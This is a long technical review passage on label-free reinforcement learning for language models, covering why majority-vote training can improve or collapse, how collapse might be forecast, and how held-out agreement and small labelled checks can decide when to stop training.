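He and colleagues first tested this on single questions, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 questions from MATH-500 for 100 passes. The reward was trajectory-level entropy, so the runs are better evidence about confidence rewards than about voting. To see what the model had settled on, they looked at its greedy answer, the one it produces by always choosing the most probable next token.

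In 22 of the 25 single-question runs, training only made the model more confident in its starting answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the two runs that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct even while the greedy answer was still wrong.

They then chose six questions on which the highest-rewarded response was mostly wrong, trained on each one alone, and tested the model on two other questions. Training reinforced the errors on the six, but the model went from wrong to right on both test questions. These were the two questions on which the model had improved when trained on them directly. The model was evidently already close to answering them correctly, so they make a favourable test.

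A larger experiment gives better evidence. He et al. sampled 64 responses to each question in DAPO-17k and selected 32 questions on which a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. They trained on these with 8 rollouts per question. The vote was right on one or two questions at a few early steps, and on none after 100 steps. Agreement still rose towards 1, and accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

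This run failed completely if the goal was to answer the 32 training questions correctly, but it did some good if they were only training material. Someone tracking flips on these questions would have seen every answer settle, and with labels would have known that the settled answers were wrong, but neither fact would have been a reason to stop. The improvement may also come partly from better answer formatting, which the experiment doesn't separate from better reasoning.

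### How errors can cancel within a batch

Wilson explains how training on wrong answers can still improve a model. One update adds up the gradients of all the questions in a batch. Suppose there are $B$ questions, each gradient has length $s$, and $\bar\rho$ is the average cosine between pairs of gradients, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they all point the same way. The length of the sum is

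$$s\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\bar\rho\big)}$$

The sum of 100 unrelated gradients of length $s$ has length $10s$, and the sum of 100 identical ones has length $100s$. Even slight alignment makes the sum noticeably longer. In Qwen3-4B-Base, gradients computed with true labels had an average cosine of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right, which gives a length of about $18s$. The errors from wrong majority labels had an average cosine of about 0.0002, so 100 of them add up to about $10s$. As the batch grows, the part of the update that questions share therefore grows faster than the errors do. Wilson estimates that the shared part begins to dominate at around 37 to 50 questions, and the batches in this experiment had 256.

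Training on the rest of the batch can even outweigh the effect of a question's own wrong label. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

The effect also appeared on new questions. Wilson tested the model on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would have changed. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong. A flip can therefore be a correction, but the flip rate doesn't distinguish corrections from new errors.

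In this account, errors do more harm when they resemble one another. When Wilson reversed 20% of the true rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction. When the reversals followed a rule based on response length, reversing 20% reduced the cosine with the true-label update to 0.29, and reversing 31% made it negative. One misconception that affects many questions could therefore harm a model more than a larger number of unrelated errors.

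The experiment covers only the start of training, in a 20-step run that used one model and drew new questions at each step. Over nine of those steps, the errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The share of responses with a readable answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20, and token entropy rose sharply after step 15. Wilson did not analyse what followed, so the run provides no evidence that errors continue to cancel once a model starts to fail.

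### What happens without the wrong votes

Results from longer runs are less reassuring. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied R-Zero) trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on DAPO-17k for two passes, or about 540 steps of 64 questions. Under majority voting, accuracy rose and then fell rapidly. The share of correct pseudo-labels had been declining steadily before accuracy fell.

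In a second set of runs, Wang and colleagues compared each vote with the true answer and gave zero weight in the update to questions with a wrong pseudo-label. With all other settings unchanged, training was stable. They found the same pattern with Phi4-mini-instruct, a model from another family, and on a set of logic puzzles. They conclude that wrong pseudo-labels are the main cause of collapse.

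This is strong evidence that collapse needs wrong labels, but it doesn't show how the collapse begins. The masked runs in effect train on true answers, using only the questions where the model's vote is right. If the model began to answer 1 to everything, the mask would remove nearly every question on which 1 was wrong, so it would stop a shared-answer collapse whatever had started it. The mask also shrinks the batch, and masking an equal number of random questions would show whether that matters.

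Some wrong labels do more harm than others. Wang and colleagues measure the harm by the distance between two lists of advantages, one computed from the pseudo-label and one from the true answer. In the earlier example with five votes for 12 and three for 15, if 15 is correct, every advantage has the wrong sign and the distance is 5.7, the largest possible with eight rollouts. If the correct answer is 20, which no rollout gave, the true label would produce no update, and the distance is 2.8.

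They then corrected a limited number of wrong labels during training. Correcting randomly chosen labels did not prevent collapse, but correcting those with the largest distances mostly did. Calculating the distance requires the true answers, and the flip rate would be a poor substitute. If seven rollouts give a wrong answer and the eighth is right, the distance is again 5.7, yet the majority answer would rarely flip.

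### How far dataset size explains the difference

The small training set probably explains why He and colleagues' 32 wrong answers did so little damage. With so few questions, the rollouts soon all agree and the updates stop. With 17,000 questions, each new batch brings more split votes, and those won by a wrong answer keep pushing the model toward it.

Wang and colleagues saw collapse in two passes, during which each question comes up only twice, so the collapse can't result from rewarding the same wrong answer to a question hundreds of times. The errors must have spread through the shared parameters, as they do in Ding's model. Wilson warns that errors may accumulate when training returns to the same questions, but He and colleagues repeated each of their 32 questions 600 times, and this repetition alone was evidently not enough to cause collapse.

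Run length is a more likely explanation than training-set size for why Wilson's result differs from the masking experiment's, since both used large training sets. Wilson's model had processed about 5,000 questions after 20 steps, while each of Wang and colleagues' runs processed nearly 35,000, counting repeats. The number of questions per update may also matter. Wang and colleagues used 32, below the 37 to 50 at which Wilson found that the shared signal begins to dominate. This would fit He and colleagues' finding that small mini-batches make collapse happen sooner, but nobody has measured how well the errors cancel in a run that later collapsed.

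Training set size also can't explain the differences Lin and colleagues found, since all three of their models trained on the same 500 questions from MATH-500. Accuracy before training doesn't explain them either. Qwen3-4B started at 52.9%, well below Qwen2.5-7B's 77.2%, yet far fewer of its questions degraded.

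## Forecasts made before training or from a short trial run

Neither the questions nor the starting accuracy explains why some models degrade so much more than others, so it would help to measure a model's resistance to collapse before a long run. One way is to train a copy of the model until it collapses. He et al. run majority-vote training on DAPO-17k and record the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%, which they call the Model Collapse Step. They reason that a model whose confident answers are mostly right can sharpen for longer before its errors dominate.

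They tried this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, to predict how much each would gain on AIME 2024 from one pass through DAPO-17k with true answers. Models that took longer to collapse gained more. The step at which a model collapsed also predicted its gain more reliably than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, which reflects how many problems a model solves occasionally but not consistently.

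To shorten the trial, He and colleagues used mini-batches of 1 and 8 rollouts. The seven models then collapsed at steps 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195, and their ranking stayed roughly the same as under gentler settings. The authors estimate that the trials use 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, against 6.66 billion for the labelled training they are meant to replace. Both estimates are based on about 7,000 tokens per response, close to the length limit. The lower estimate is also based on 32 questions per step, and with the default of 64 it would be about 2.4 billion. Counted the same way, drawing 256 responses to each of the 30 AIME problems takes under 0.4 billion tokens, so pass@256 still uses the fewest tokens of the three.

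More rollouts also make the model collapse in fewer steps, but they don't reduce the compute the trial needs. In the tuning runs, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and lasted the full pass of about 270 steps with 8. The 32-rollout run was shorter but generated more than twice as many responses.

The correlation is based on only seven models, and their collapse steps form two clusters, 14 to 22 and 112 to 195. If the three models that collapsed early also gained the least from labelled training, the gap between the clusters alone would produce a strong correlation, whatever the order within each cluster.

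### Labels in a label-free measure

He and colleagues list the Model Collapse Step as requiring no ground truth. The reward used in the trial needs no labels, but measuring reward accuracy does. They neither propose nor test a label-free substitute.

A label-free check for reward accuracy below 1% could probably be built. Wrong answers outside the majority still correctly get a reward of 0, so reward accuracy can fall that low only if nearly every majority vote is wrong and almost no rollouts give other wrong answers. In practice, this means near-total agreement among rollouts, which a trainer can measure without labels. In one of the model comparisons, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached full agreement by step 180, and its reward accuracy was near zero by step 200.

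A better candidate is the first step at which agreement exceeds 99% and most questions share the same majority answer. Agreement alone would not be enough, because the runs on 32 questions reached full agreement without collapsing. Nobody has checked whether ranking the seven models by this step would give the same order.

The 1% threshold also depends on the answer key. If a collapsed model answers 1 to every question and 1 is correct for 2% of them, reward accuracy stays at 2% and the trial never ends. With four-option multiple-choice questions, it would stay near 25%. He et al. count robustness to multiple choice as an advantage of the collapse step over pass@k. Multiple choice does inflate pass@k, since 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time. But the collapse step avoids the problem only because the trial uses open-answer questions.

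### From the collapse step to the accuracy peak

A larger problem for anyone planning a label-free run is that He and colleagues validated the measure against gains from labelled training. They do suggest that short trials could help with early stopping, and they describe the collapse step as the point where sharpening turns from helpful to harmful. That description fits the accuracy peak much better, because the model has almost no accuracy left to lose by the time reward accuracy is below 1%.

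They base this interpretation on the sharpening theorem. But the theorem assumes that no majority answer changes, so it can't explain a drop this large.

To choose a stopping step based on a collapse step, a trainer would need to know how far along the way to collapse a run usually peaks. Shafayat and colleagues' run peaked no later than halfway to the step at which they found its outputs unusable. However, this is only one run, and the collapse began some time before they read the outputs.

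The step at which a model collapses under the harsh settings also has to be converted to the settings of the full run. He and colleagues report that the longer-lasting models collapsed at least 50 steps sooner under the harsh settings, but the conversion depends on the ratio between the two collapse times, which can be large. In the tuning runs, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within 20 steps with mini-batches of 1, whereas under the default settings it lasted the full pass, at least 13 times as long. One reason may be that small mini-batches lead to many updates per step. The rewards come from votes taken before those updates, so the later updates use rewards that no longer fit the model. A trial under these settings therefore partly measures how well a model tolerates outdated rewards, which matters less in a run with one update per step.

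### Which models last longer

He et al. also compared base models with versions that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example responses. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an SFT model, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and its SFT version improved at first but collapsed later.

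In both pairs, the base model started with higher token entropy and collapsed sooner. This agrees with Ding's prediction that less confident models collapse with fewer training questions. It also counts against the idea that high entropy protects a model by keeping more reasoning paths open. But the models in each pair also differ in their training, so the comparison can't show that higher entropy caused the earlier collapse.

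A wider comparison of 11 models casts doubt on simple rules, such as using instruction tuning to predict how long a model will last. Among the Llama models, the instruction-tuned version lasted longest. Among the small Qwen models, however, both the instruction-tuned and base versions reached full agreement by step 180, while agreement in the mathematics and SFT versions stayed between 0.3 and 0.6.

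Larger models collapsed sooner. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3B Llama model lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8B counterpart. He et al. suggest that larger models react more strongly to noisy rewards. If so, the collapse step reflects this sensitivity as well as how well a model's confidence matches correctness. A large model could collapse early because it learns quickly from bad rewards, and the same ability might help it when the rewards are good.

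### A race between two answers

A forecast for a single question can be much more precise. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang and colleagues calculate which answer the model will settle on when two answers start almost level. The first votes matter most. Each is close to a coin toss, but its result shifts the model slightly towards the winning answer. Once one answer has a clear lead, it wins most of the later votes and its lead keeps growing.

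Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the starting probabilities of the leader and the runner-up, and $\zeta = \ln(p_1/p_2)$ the gap between them. If each answer has a separate score that only its own updates change, then for small steps

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $\eta$ is the effective step size, which determines how far one update moves the gap. The constant $\bar\sigma$ is the total noise from all the votes, where later votes count less because the gap has had time to grow. With only two possible answers, $\bar\sigma^2 = v/(2r)$, where $v$ is the variance of the push from one vote at a tie and $r$ is the rate at which a small lead grows.

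With eight rollouts and each advantage equal to the reward minus the group's mean, counting the possible votes gives $v = 0.198$ and $r = 0.410$, so $\bar\sigma$ is 0.49. If the model answers 12 with probability 0.51 and 15 with probability 0.49, the gap is 0.040. At a step size of 0.02, the fraction in the formula is 0.58, and the answer 15 wins about 28% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other starting probabilities. The formula becomes less accurate as the step size grows.

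| Starting probabilities | Runner-up wins, step size 0.02 | Runner-up wins, step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 28% | 40% |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 12% | 30% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | Almost never | 0.5% |

If the model gives the leading answer with probability 0.55 and the runner-up with probability 0.45, a majority vote over eight rollouts picks the runner-up 39% of the time, with ties broken at random. But at the smaller step size, the runner-up almost never ends up dominant, because the model averages over many votes before either answer dominates. With small steps, small samples are therefore less likely to overturn the initial majority than the error rate of a single vote suggests.

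This averaging requires the same question to come up repeatedly. At a step size of 0.02, about 90% of the noise that decides the outcome comes from the first 140 votes on the question. At a step size of 0.1, it comes from the first 28. In one pass through DAPO-17k, each question is voted on only once, so the formula suits test-time training on a small set better than one long pass through a large one.

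### Tests on multiple-choice questions

In a language model, an update that lowers the score of one answer also changes the scores of the others, by amounts that a matrix called the kernel describes. Suppose several unpopular answers are losing votes, and the score of the answer 12 is more closely tied to theirs than the score of 15 is. Training then lowers the score of 12 along with theirs, so 15 can be more likely to win even though it starts slightly behind. Hwang and colleagues found that a formula without this effect fitted their results only if they multiplied the step size by between 12 and 40.

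For their main forecast, they therefore measured the kernel before training, held it fixed, and simulated the race 2,000 times. They tested this forecast on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 500 questions per model from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice benchmark. Each run trained the model on one question until one letter reached a probability of 0.95. They finalized the forecasts before any training started.

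For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression to the actual outcomes, using the starting gap, the largest starting probability and the starting entropy. They evaluated both methods by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The simulation scored between 0.12 and 0.16 and the regression between 0.18 and 0.23. The simulation was more accurate even though it had not been fitted to the outcomes, which is good evidence that the kernel contains information about the race.

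These scores cover only runs where the simulated chance that the leader would lose was between 1% and 99%. The probabilities were too extreme for the two smaller models and not extreme enough for the 7B model, and the team doesn't claim that they are calibrated.

Training on several questions together made the initial majority answer less likely to win. In sets of 64 questions, it won on 68% of them, close to the 67% forecast by a simulation that included the influence between questions. It would have won on 83% if each question had been trained on separately. Influence between questions can therefore overturn many majorities in a pretrained model, at least on questions like these.

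Like the label-free signals, the forecast does not depend on the answer key, so an answer with a high chance of winning may still be wrong. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. A 28% chance that the runner-up wins is a 28% chance of gaining the right answer on those questions, but a 28% chance of losing it on questions where the leader is right. A flip during training can likewise be a gain or a loss, but the forecast is available before the first update.

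The forecast is hard to apply to mathematics mainly because it is restricted to single-token answers. In these tests, the model chose a letter immediately, so each answer had one score and the kernel had ten rows. A model solving a competition problem writes hundreds of tokens first, and the probability that it answers 12 is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to 12. Nobody has tested the forecast in that setting. The runs also used no KL penalty and no clipping, a common limit on how much one update can change the model. They trained only small added matrices (LoRA), which helps keep the kernel stable until the race between answers is over.

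### Forecasting collapse from the initial kernel

Ding used a similar kernel to forecast the collapse of whole runs in the small Transformer. Each entry in this matrix describes how much an update on one question shifts the answer to another. Ding reduced the matrix to a few averages, including how strongly updates push all questions towards the same answer and how strongly they reinforce the answers the network already prefers. Ding then ran a simulation with these averages and the network's starting confidence to estimate the probability of collapse.

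The test covered 154 combinations of network, temperature and number of questions, with six runs each. The forecast matched the majority outcome of the six runs in 71% of the combinations, while always predicting collapse would have matched it in 73%. The simulation's average predicted probability of collapse was 46%, but 71% of the runs collapsed.

The forecast was better at ranking runs by risk. When comparing one run that collapsed with one that didn't, it gave the collapsed run the higher risk about 87% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from recognising the networks Ding had built without a shared direction, which never collapsed. Among the ordinary networks, the forecast was right in 67% of combinations, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 81%.

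In 43 combinations the networks mostly collapsed after a forecast of stability, and in only one did they mostly stay stable after a forecast of collapse. From these counts, about 69 of the 70 forecasts of collapse were right, but roughly half of the 84 forecasts of stability were wrong. Without the specially built networks, about three quarters of the stability forecasts were wrong. A trainer could therefore take a forecast of collapse seriously but could not rely on a forecast of stability.

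The forecasts fail partly because the kernel changes during training. In one network, the average that measures protection against collapse fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through the data. Measuring it again later helps little, because the outcome may already be settled by then. But the forecasts also missed many collapses in the ordinary networks, whose kernels changed much less.

Reducing the kernel to averages may be another cause. Hwang and colleagues' forecasts also failed badly when they summarised the kernel as a single number, but worked when they kept the whole matrix. The full matrix is manageable for ten letters and a few dozen questions, but it would be enormous for 17,000 questions with long responses.

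### Setting a training budget in advance

The safest use of these forecasts is to compare candidate models, because their ranking by collapse step stayed roughly the same across mini-batch sizes and numbers of rollouts. A model that collapses at step 14 in a harsh trial is probably a worse choice for a long label-free run than one that collapses at step 195. If the first model is the only option, its early collapse is still a reason to plan a shorter run and save checkpoints more often.

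The trial should use the same questions as the planned run. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for one pass on each of four mathematics sets. On the two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 questions, reward rose while accuracy fell. The runs on sets of 8,000 and 17,000 were still steady or improving. At 64 questions per step, one pass takes about 125 steps on the smallest set and 875 on the largest, so "one pass" says little about training length unless the size of the set is also given. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of more questions from the effect of longer training.

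For small multiple-choice sets, the race forecast could help a trainer decide which questions to train on. The trainer could leave out questions whose outcome is still open or, as Hwang and colleagues suggest, label them. Questions with a near-certain winning answer need less attention if the aim is to predict the final answers, but some of those winning answers will be wrong.

Forecasting the stopping step would need a different experiment. For a range of models, researchers would have to record the collapse step in a short trial and the accuracy peak in a full label-free run. They would then use some of the models to choose the fraction of the collapse step at which to stop, and measure the stopping loss on the others. If the fraction turned out to be similar across models, researchers could use a trial of a few dozen steps to set the length of a run. If the trial used harsh settings, the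 fraction would also have to account for the difference between the trial and an ordinary run, which was at least a factor of 13 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and may vary between models.

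## Stopping rules put to the test: held-out self-consistency and small labelled checks

A short trial can suggest a training budget, but during the run the trainer has to judge whether the model is getting better or worse. Agreement among the model's answers to the training questions is a poor guide, partly because the updates directly increase it. Self-consistency on held-out questions avoids this problem because the model never trains on them.

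### Agreement outside the training set

Training never rewards answers to held-out questions, so agreement among the model's answers to them can rise only through the parameters that all questions share. In a run that trains on 32 questions, agreement on those questions approaches 1 regardless of what happens on others. Comparing it with agreement on held-out questions would show how much of the consensus the model has memorised.

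Held-out questions don't protect against a shift that affects every question. A model that answers 1 to everything also answers 1 to questions it has never seen, because the same parameters produce both sets of answers, so its held-out self-consistency is 100%. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that majority voting with shared parameters inevitably leads to one answer for all inputs, but "inevitably" is too strong, since several of the runs described above stayed stable.

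He and colleagues' run on DAPO-17k already provides some evidence about held-out self-consistency. Their curves cover about one pass through the data set, and in a first pass every question is new to the model when it writes its rollouts. Their agreement curve therefore in effect shows held-out self-consistency, measured on different questions at each step. Agreement rose while accuracy fell, and a separate held-out set would very probably have shown the same.

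A fixed held-out set is still useful for other signals. Because the questions are the same at every check, a trainer can count how many majority answers have changed and how many questions share an answer, without the noise from a new batch.

### When agreement estimates accuracy

Agreement equals accuracy, on average, if answers that the model gives with probability $p$ are right a share $p$ of the time. A model with this property is calibrated. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $k$ to question $x$, and let $y(x)$ be the correct answer. Then

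$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p_{y(x)}(x)\big], \qquad \text{pair agreement} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k p_k(x)^2\Big]$$

where pair agreement is the chance that two rollouts for the same question give the same answer. Take all the answers, across all questions, that have probability 0.3. Each contributes 0.3², or 0.09, to the sum for pair agreement. Each contributes 0.3 to the sum for accuracy if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Calibration means that 30% of them are right, so the average contribution to accuracy is also 0.09. The same holds at every other probability, and the two totals are equal.

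Pair agreement differs from the agreement rate. With five rollouts ending in 12 and three in 15, the agreement rate is 0.625, but only 13 of the 28 pairs match, or 0.46. For a calibrated model, pair agreement estimates how often a single rollout is right, and the agreement rate estimates how often the majority answer is right. The agreement rate is biased upwards when there are few rollouts. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the most frequent answer among 8 rollouts gets 64% of the votes on average, rather than 50%. Counting pairs avoids this bias.

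The method comes from image classification. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in random details of training, and counted how often they disagreed on unlabelled test images (*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, 2021). On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, pairs that saw the same images in a different order had an average test error of 33.5% and disagreed on 30.2% of the images. Pairs with different starting parameters and different training images had an error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%. Disagreement therefore estimated the error to within about one to three percentage points without test labels.

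They also proved that the expected gap between disagreement and error is at most the calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. Their theorem covers two samples from a single calibrated network, the case that matters for rollouts. But their experiments compared separately trained networks, whose combined predictions tend to be well calibrated, and they note that earlier research found that single networks are usually overconfident. The theorem therefore carries over to language models more easily than the experiments do.

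Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the theory may be impractical. They show that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an error estimate matters most. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, as Jiang and colleagues concede. The need for labels applies fully to label-free training, but the calibration problem is reversed, because calibration there gets worse as disagreement shrinks.

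### Calibration before and during training

Before label-free training, agreement among a model's answers does help predict whether the majority answer is correct. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers to each question in a DAPO set from Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, and plotted how often the majority answer was right against the number of votes it received. Larger majorities were right more often, and accuracy dropped sharply where the majority was small.

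For votes to be calibrated, accuracy must match the vote share, not just rise with it. An answer with 16 of the 64 votes should be right a quarter of the time, and one with 48 votes three quarters of the time. The plot for OctoThinker also ends near 50 votes, so it doesn't cover the nearly unanimous answers that training produces. Shafayat and colleagues likewise found that majority answers were more accurate than single responses on three test sets, but they pooled all questions above each agreement cutoff, so calibration at any particular level is hard to check.

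Training on agreement then destroys any calibration the model had, because it makes the model more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated before training on 100 held-out questions with two possible answers each. Its leading answer has probability 0.70 on every question and is right on 70 of them. The table shows what happens if training raises that probability by the same amount on every question.

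| Probability of the leading answer | Pair agreement | Accuracy | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 points |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 16 points |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 30 points |

Accuracy at least rises along with agreement in this example, which it would not do in a shared-answer collapse.

Yu and colleagues' method gives less weight to questions with small majorities, using weights computed once from the starting model. Updating the weights during training worked less well, which fits this account. This evidence is indirect because the weights also change what the model learns. Redrawing the reliability plot at several checkpoints, including some after the accuracy peak, would be a more direct test.

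A trainer with some labels could measure how agreement relates to accuracy at the start of training and use that relationship to correct later estimates. In the example, this correction would soon be out of date, because an agreement of 0.82 would have corresponded to a different accuracy before training. Remeasuring the relationship at each checkpoint requires labelled questions, which the trainer could use to measure accuracy directly.

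A closer replication of Jiang and colleagues' experiment would train two copies of the model with different random seeds and compare their answers. In the race between two answers described earlier, if the runner-up has a 28% chance of winning, two independent runs would settle on different answers 40% of the time. The comparison would expose many answers that won by luck. It would miss wrong answers that start with a clear lead, because both runs would settle on them, and it would double the training compute.

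### Scoring the rules

None of the label-free training studies described so far reports a stopping loss for a label-free rule, and such a study may not exist yet. The closest comparison comes from supervised fine-tuning. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compares rules for choosing which checkpoint to keep, using 60 finished runs on mathematics data.

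In their label-free rule, checkpoint agreement, every checkpoint answers the same held-out questions once, and the most common answer to each question becomes its reference answer. The rule then keeps the checkpoint that matches the most reference answers. The table gives the gain over keeping the last checkpoint, measured on separate test questions. Each rule used 305 to 313 held-out examples.

| Rule | Needs labels | Gain in points | 95% interval |
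|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint agreement | No | +0.15 | −0.08 to +0.37 |
| Held-out accuracy | Yes | +0.01 | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Probability of the reference solutions | Yes | −0.70 | −1.37 to −0.09 |

The label-free rule did about as well as the accuracy-based rule, but neither clearly beat using no rule. The third rule, a standard one, did worse than using no rule. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points, so there seemed to be more to gain than any of the rules achieved. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 new runs on commonsense questions, for which they had fixed the procedure before training.

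The last checkpoint is a strong default in supervised fine-tuning, but in a label-free run it may be a collapsed model. A rule that merely avoids collapse could then gain tens of points over it. Checkpoint agreement might not avoid collapse. If 12 of a run's 20 checkpoints were saved after the collapse and all answer 1 to every question, then 1 becomes the reference answer throughout, and the rule keeps a collapsed model. Letting only the checkpoints saved so far vote would help, because when the collapse began, most of them would predate it.

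Another common approach is to choose the checkpoint with the highest training reward on new questions. *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, does this with questions generated by its pipeline and a base model as the judge. If the reward were a majority vote, the same rule would favour the checkpoint with the highest held-out agreement, which is the worst one after a shared-answer collapse. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* instead uses the rewards on the questions the model is most uncertain about, and reports results at least as good as those of validation-based selection. Under majority voting, those rewards would also measure only agreement.

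A fair test of stopping rules would hide true accuracy from them, set their thresholds on some models, and apply those thresholds unchanged to others. It would need many label-free runs, covering several models, question sets and random seeds. Some runs should stay stable, to reveal false alarms. Others should get worse from the start, making 0 the best stopping step, as with Llama-3.1-8B under every unsupervised reward in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*.

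The most important comparison is with a fixed step budget, such as the median peak step in the runs used to set the thresholds. If a rule loses 3 points on average and the fixed budget loses 2, the rule is not worth using, even if its signal seems to follow accuracy closely on a plot.

Noise would also inflate the measured stopping loss. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each accuracy measurement has an independent standard error of 1 point. The best will look about 1.9 points better than the average, so every rule will seem to have a stopping loss of that size. To avoid this, the researchers could locate the peak with half of the test questions and measure the loss on the other half.

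### What 174 labelled questions can detect

Shafayat and colleagues recommend a small labelled validation set instead. They held out 1% of DAPO and used the answers only to decide when to stop. At the step where they stopped, accuracy on all the other test sets was close to its best, because it peaked at nearly the same step on every set.

DAPO has 17,398 questions, so 1% is about 174. With one response per question, the standard error of a measured accuracy $a$ is

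$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. At an accuracy of 40%, this is 3.7 points. A fall from 40% to 5% would be unmistakable, but a fall from 40% to 38% would be lost in the noise.

More responses per question and the use of the same questions at every check both reduce the noise. When the questions are the same, the variance of the measured change between two checkpoints is

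$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{w_1 + w_2}{m}\right)$$

Here $V$ is how much the true change varies from question to question, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the average variances of a single response's score at the two checkpoints, and $m$ is the number of responses per question. The table assumes that both accuracies are near 40%, $w_1 = w_2 = 0.10$, and per-question changes have a standard deviation of 15 points.

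| Standard error of the change, 174 questions | One response each | 32 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions at each check | 5.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Same questions at each check | 3.6 points | 1.3 points |

Extra responses help little when the questions differ, because some questions are harder than others. Using the same questions removes that source of noise, and repeated sampling then removes most of the remaining noise. Even so, a 2-point fall is only about 1.5 standard errors. Detecting it 80% of the time with an ordinary test at the 5% level would take about 560 questions with 32 responses each, or about 4,400 with one response each.

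The extra responses take computing time but require no further labels, since every check uses the same labelled answers. Sampling 32 responses to each of 174 questions produces 5,568 responses, about as many as 11 training steps in Shafayat and colleagues' set-up. A check every 50 steps would therefore increase the number of responses generated by roughly a fifth.

The labelled questions should resemble those the model will face in use, because accuracy can peak at different steps on different benchmarks, as it did in the Qwen3-4B run described earlier.

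The labels could also be used for training. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, who ran the masking comparison, training on a mix of labelled questions and questions with correct votes worked nearly as well as training on true answers for most models. But they used the hidden answers to tell which votes were correct. A question used in training is also no longer a fair check of the model's progress. If there are only a couple of hundred labels, they are probably better used for monitoring, because 174 corrected questions are a small part of a 17,000-question set.

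### Repeated checks without false alarms

A trainer who checks often enough will eventually see a fall that is due only to chance. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is 64%. Reusing the same questions makes the checks less independent and lowers this risk, but the risk is still well above 5%.

If the trainer fixes the number of checks in advance, a stricter threshold solves the problem. Checking 21 checkpoints allows 210 comparisons between an earlier and a later one. Dividing the 5% risk among these comparisons means reacting only to a fall of at least about 3.5 standard errors, or about 4.5 points when the standard error is 1.3 points.

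Another method suits trainers who pay for labels one at a time and want to stop as soon as the result is clear. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, by Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026; a different team from EVOL-RL's), applies it to choosing between an old and a new version of a model. For each question, the outcome $Y$ is +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old version is right and 0 otherwise. The average of $Y$ is the change in accuracy.

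The test works like a series of bets. To test for a decline, the trainer starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by $1 - \lambda Y$ after each randomly drawn question, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a question that only the old version gets right raises the wealth by half, and one that only the new version gets right halves it. If the new version is no worse, these bets have no expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the trainer checks and whenever the labelling stops.

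The test detects a collapse quickly. Suppose accuracy falls from 40% to 5%, with only the old version right on 37% of questions and only the new one right on 2%. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by about 0.136 per question, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 22 questions. For a 2-point fall, with only the old version right on 11% of questions and only the new one right on 9%, the best bet is $\lambda = 0.1$, and the test needs about 3,000 questions. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the logarithm of the wealth would fall on average even though the new version is worse.

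Only questions on which the two versions give different final answers need labels, because matching answers are either both right or both wrong. If the answers differ on 30% of the 3,000 questions, about 900 labels are enough. The limit on undetected damage derived earlier uses the same fact. If the share of changed answers is smaller than the change in accuracy the trainer is willing to ignore, no labels are needed.

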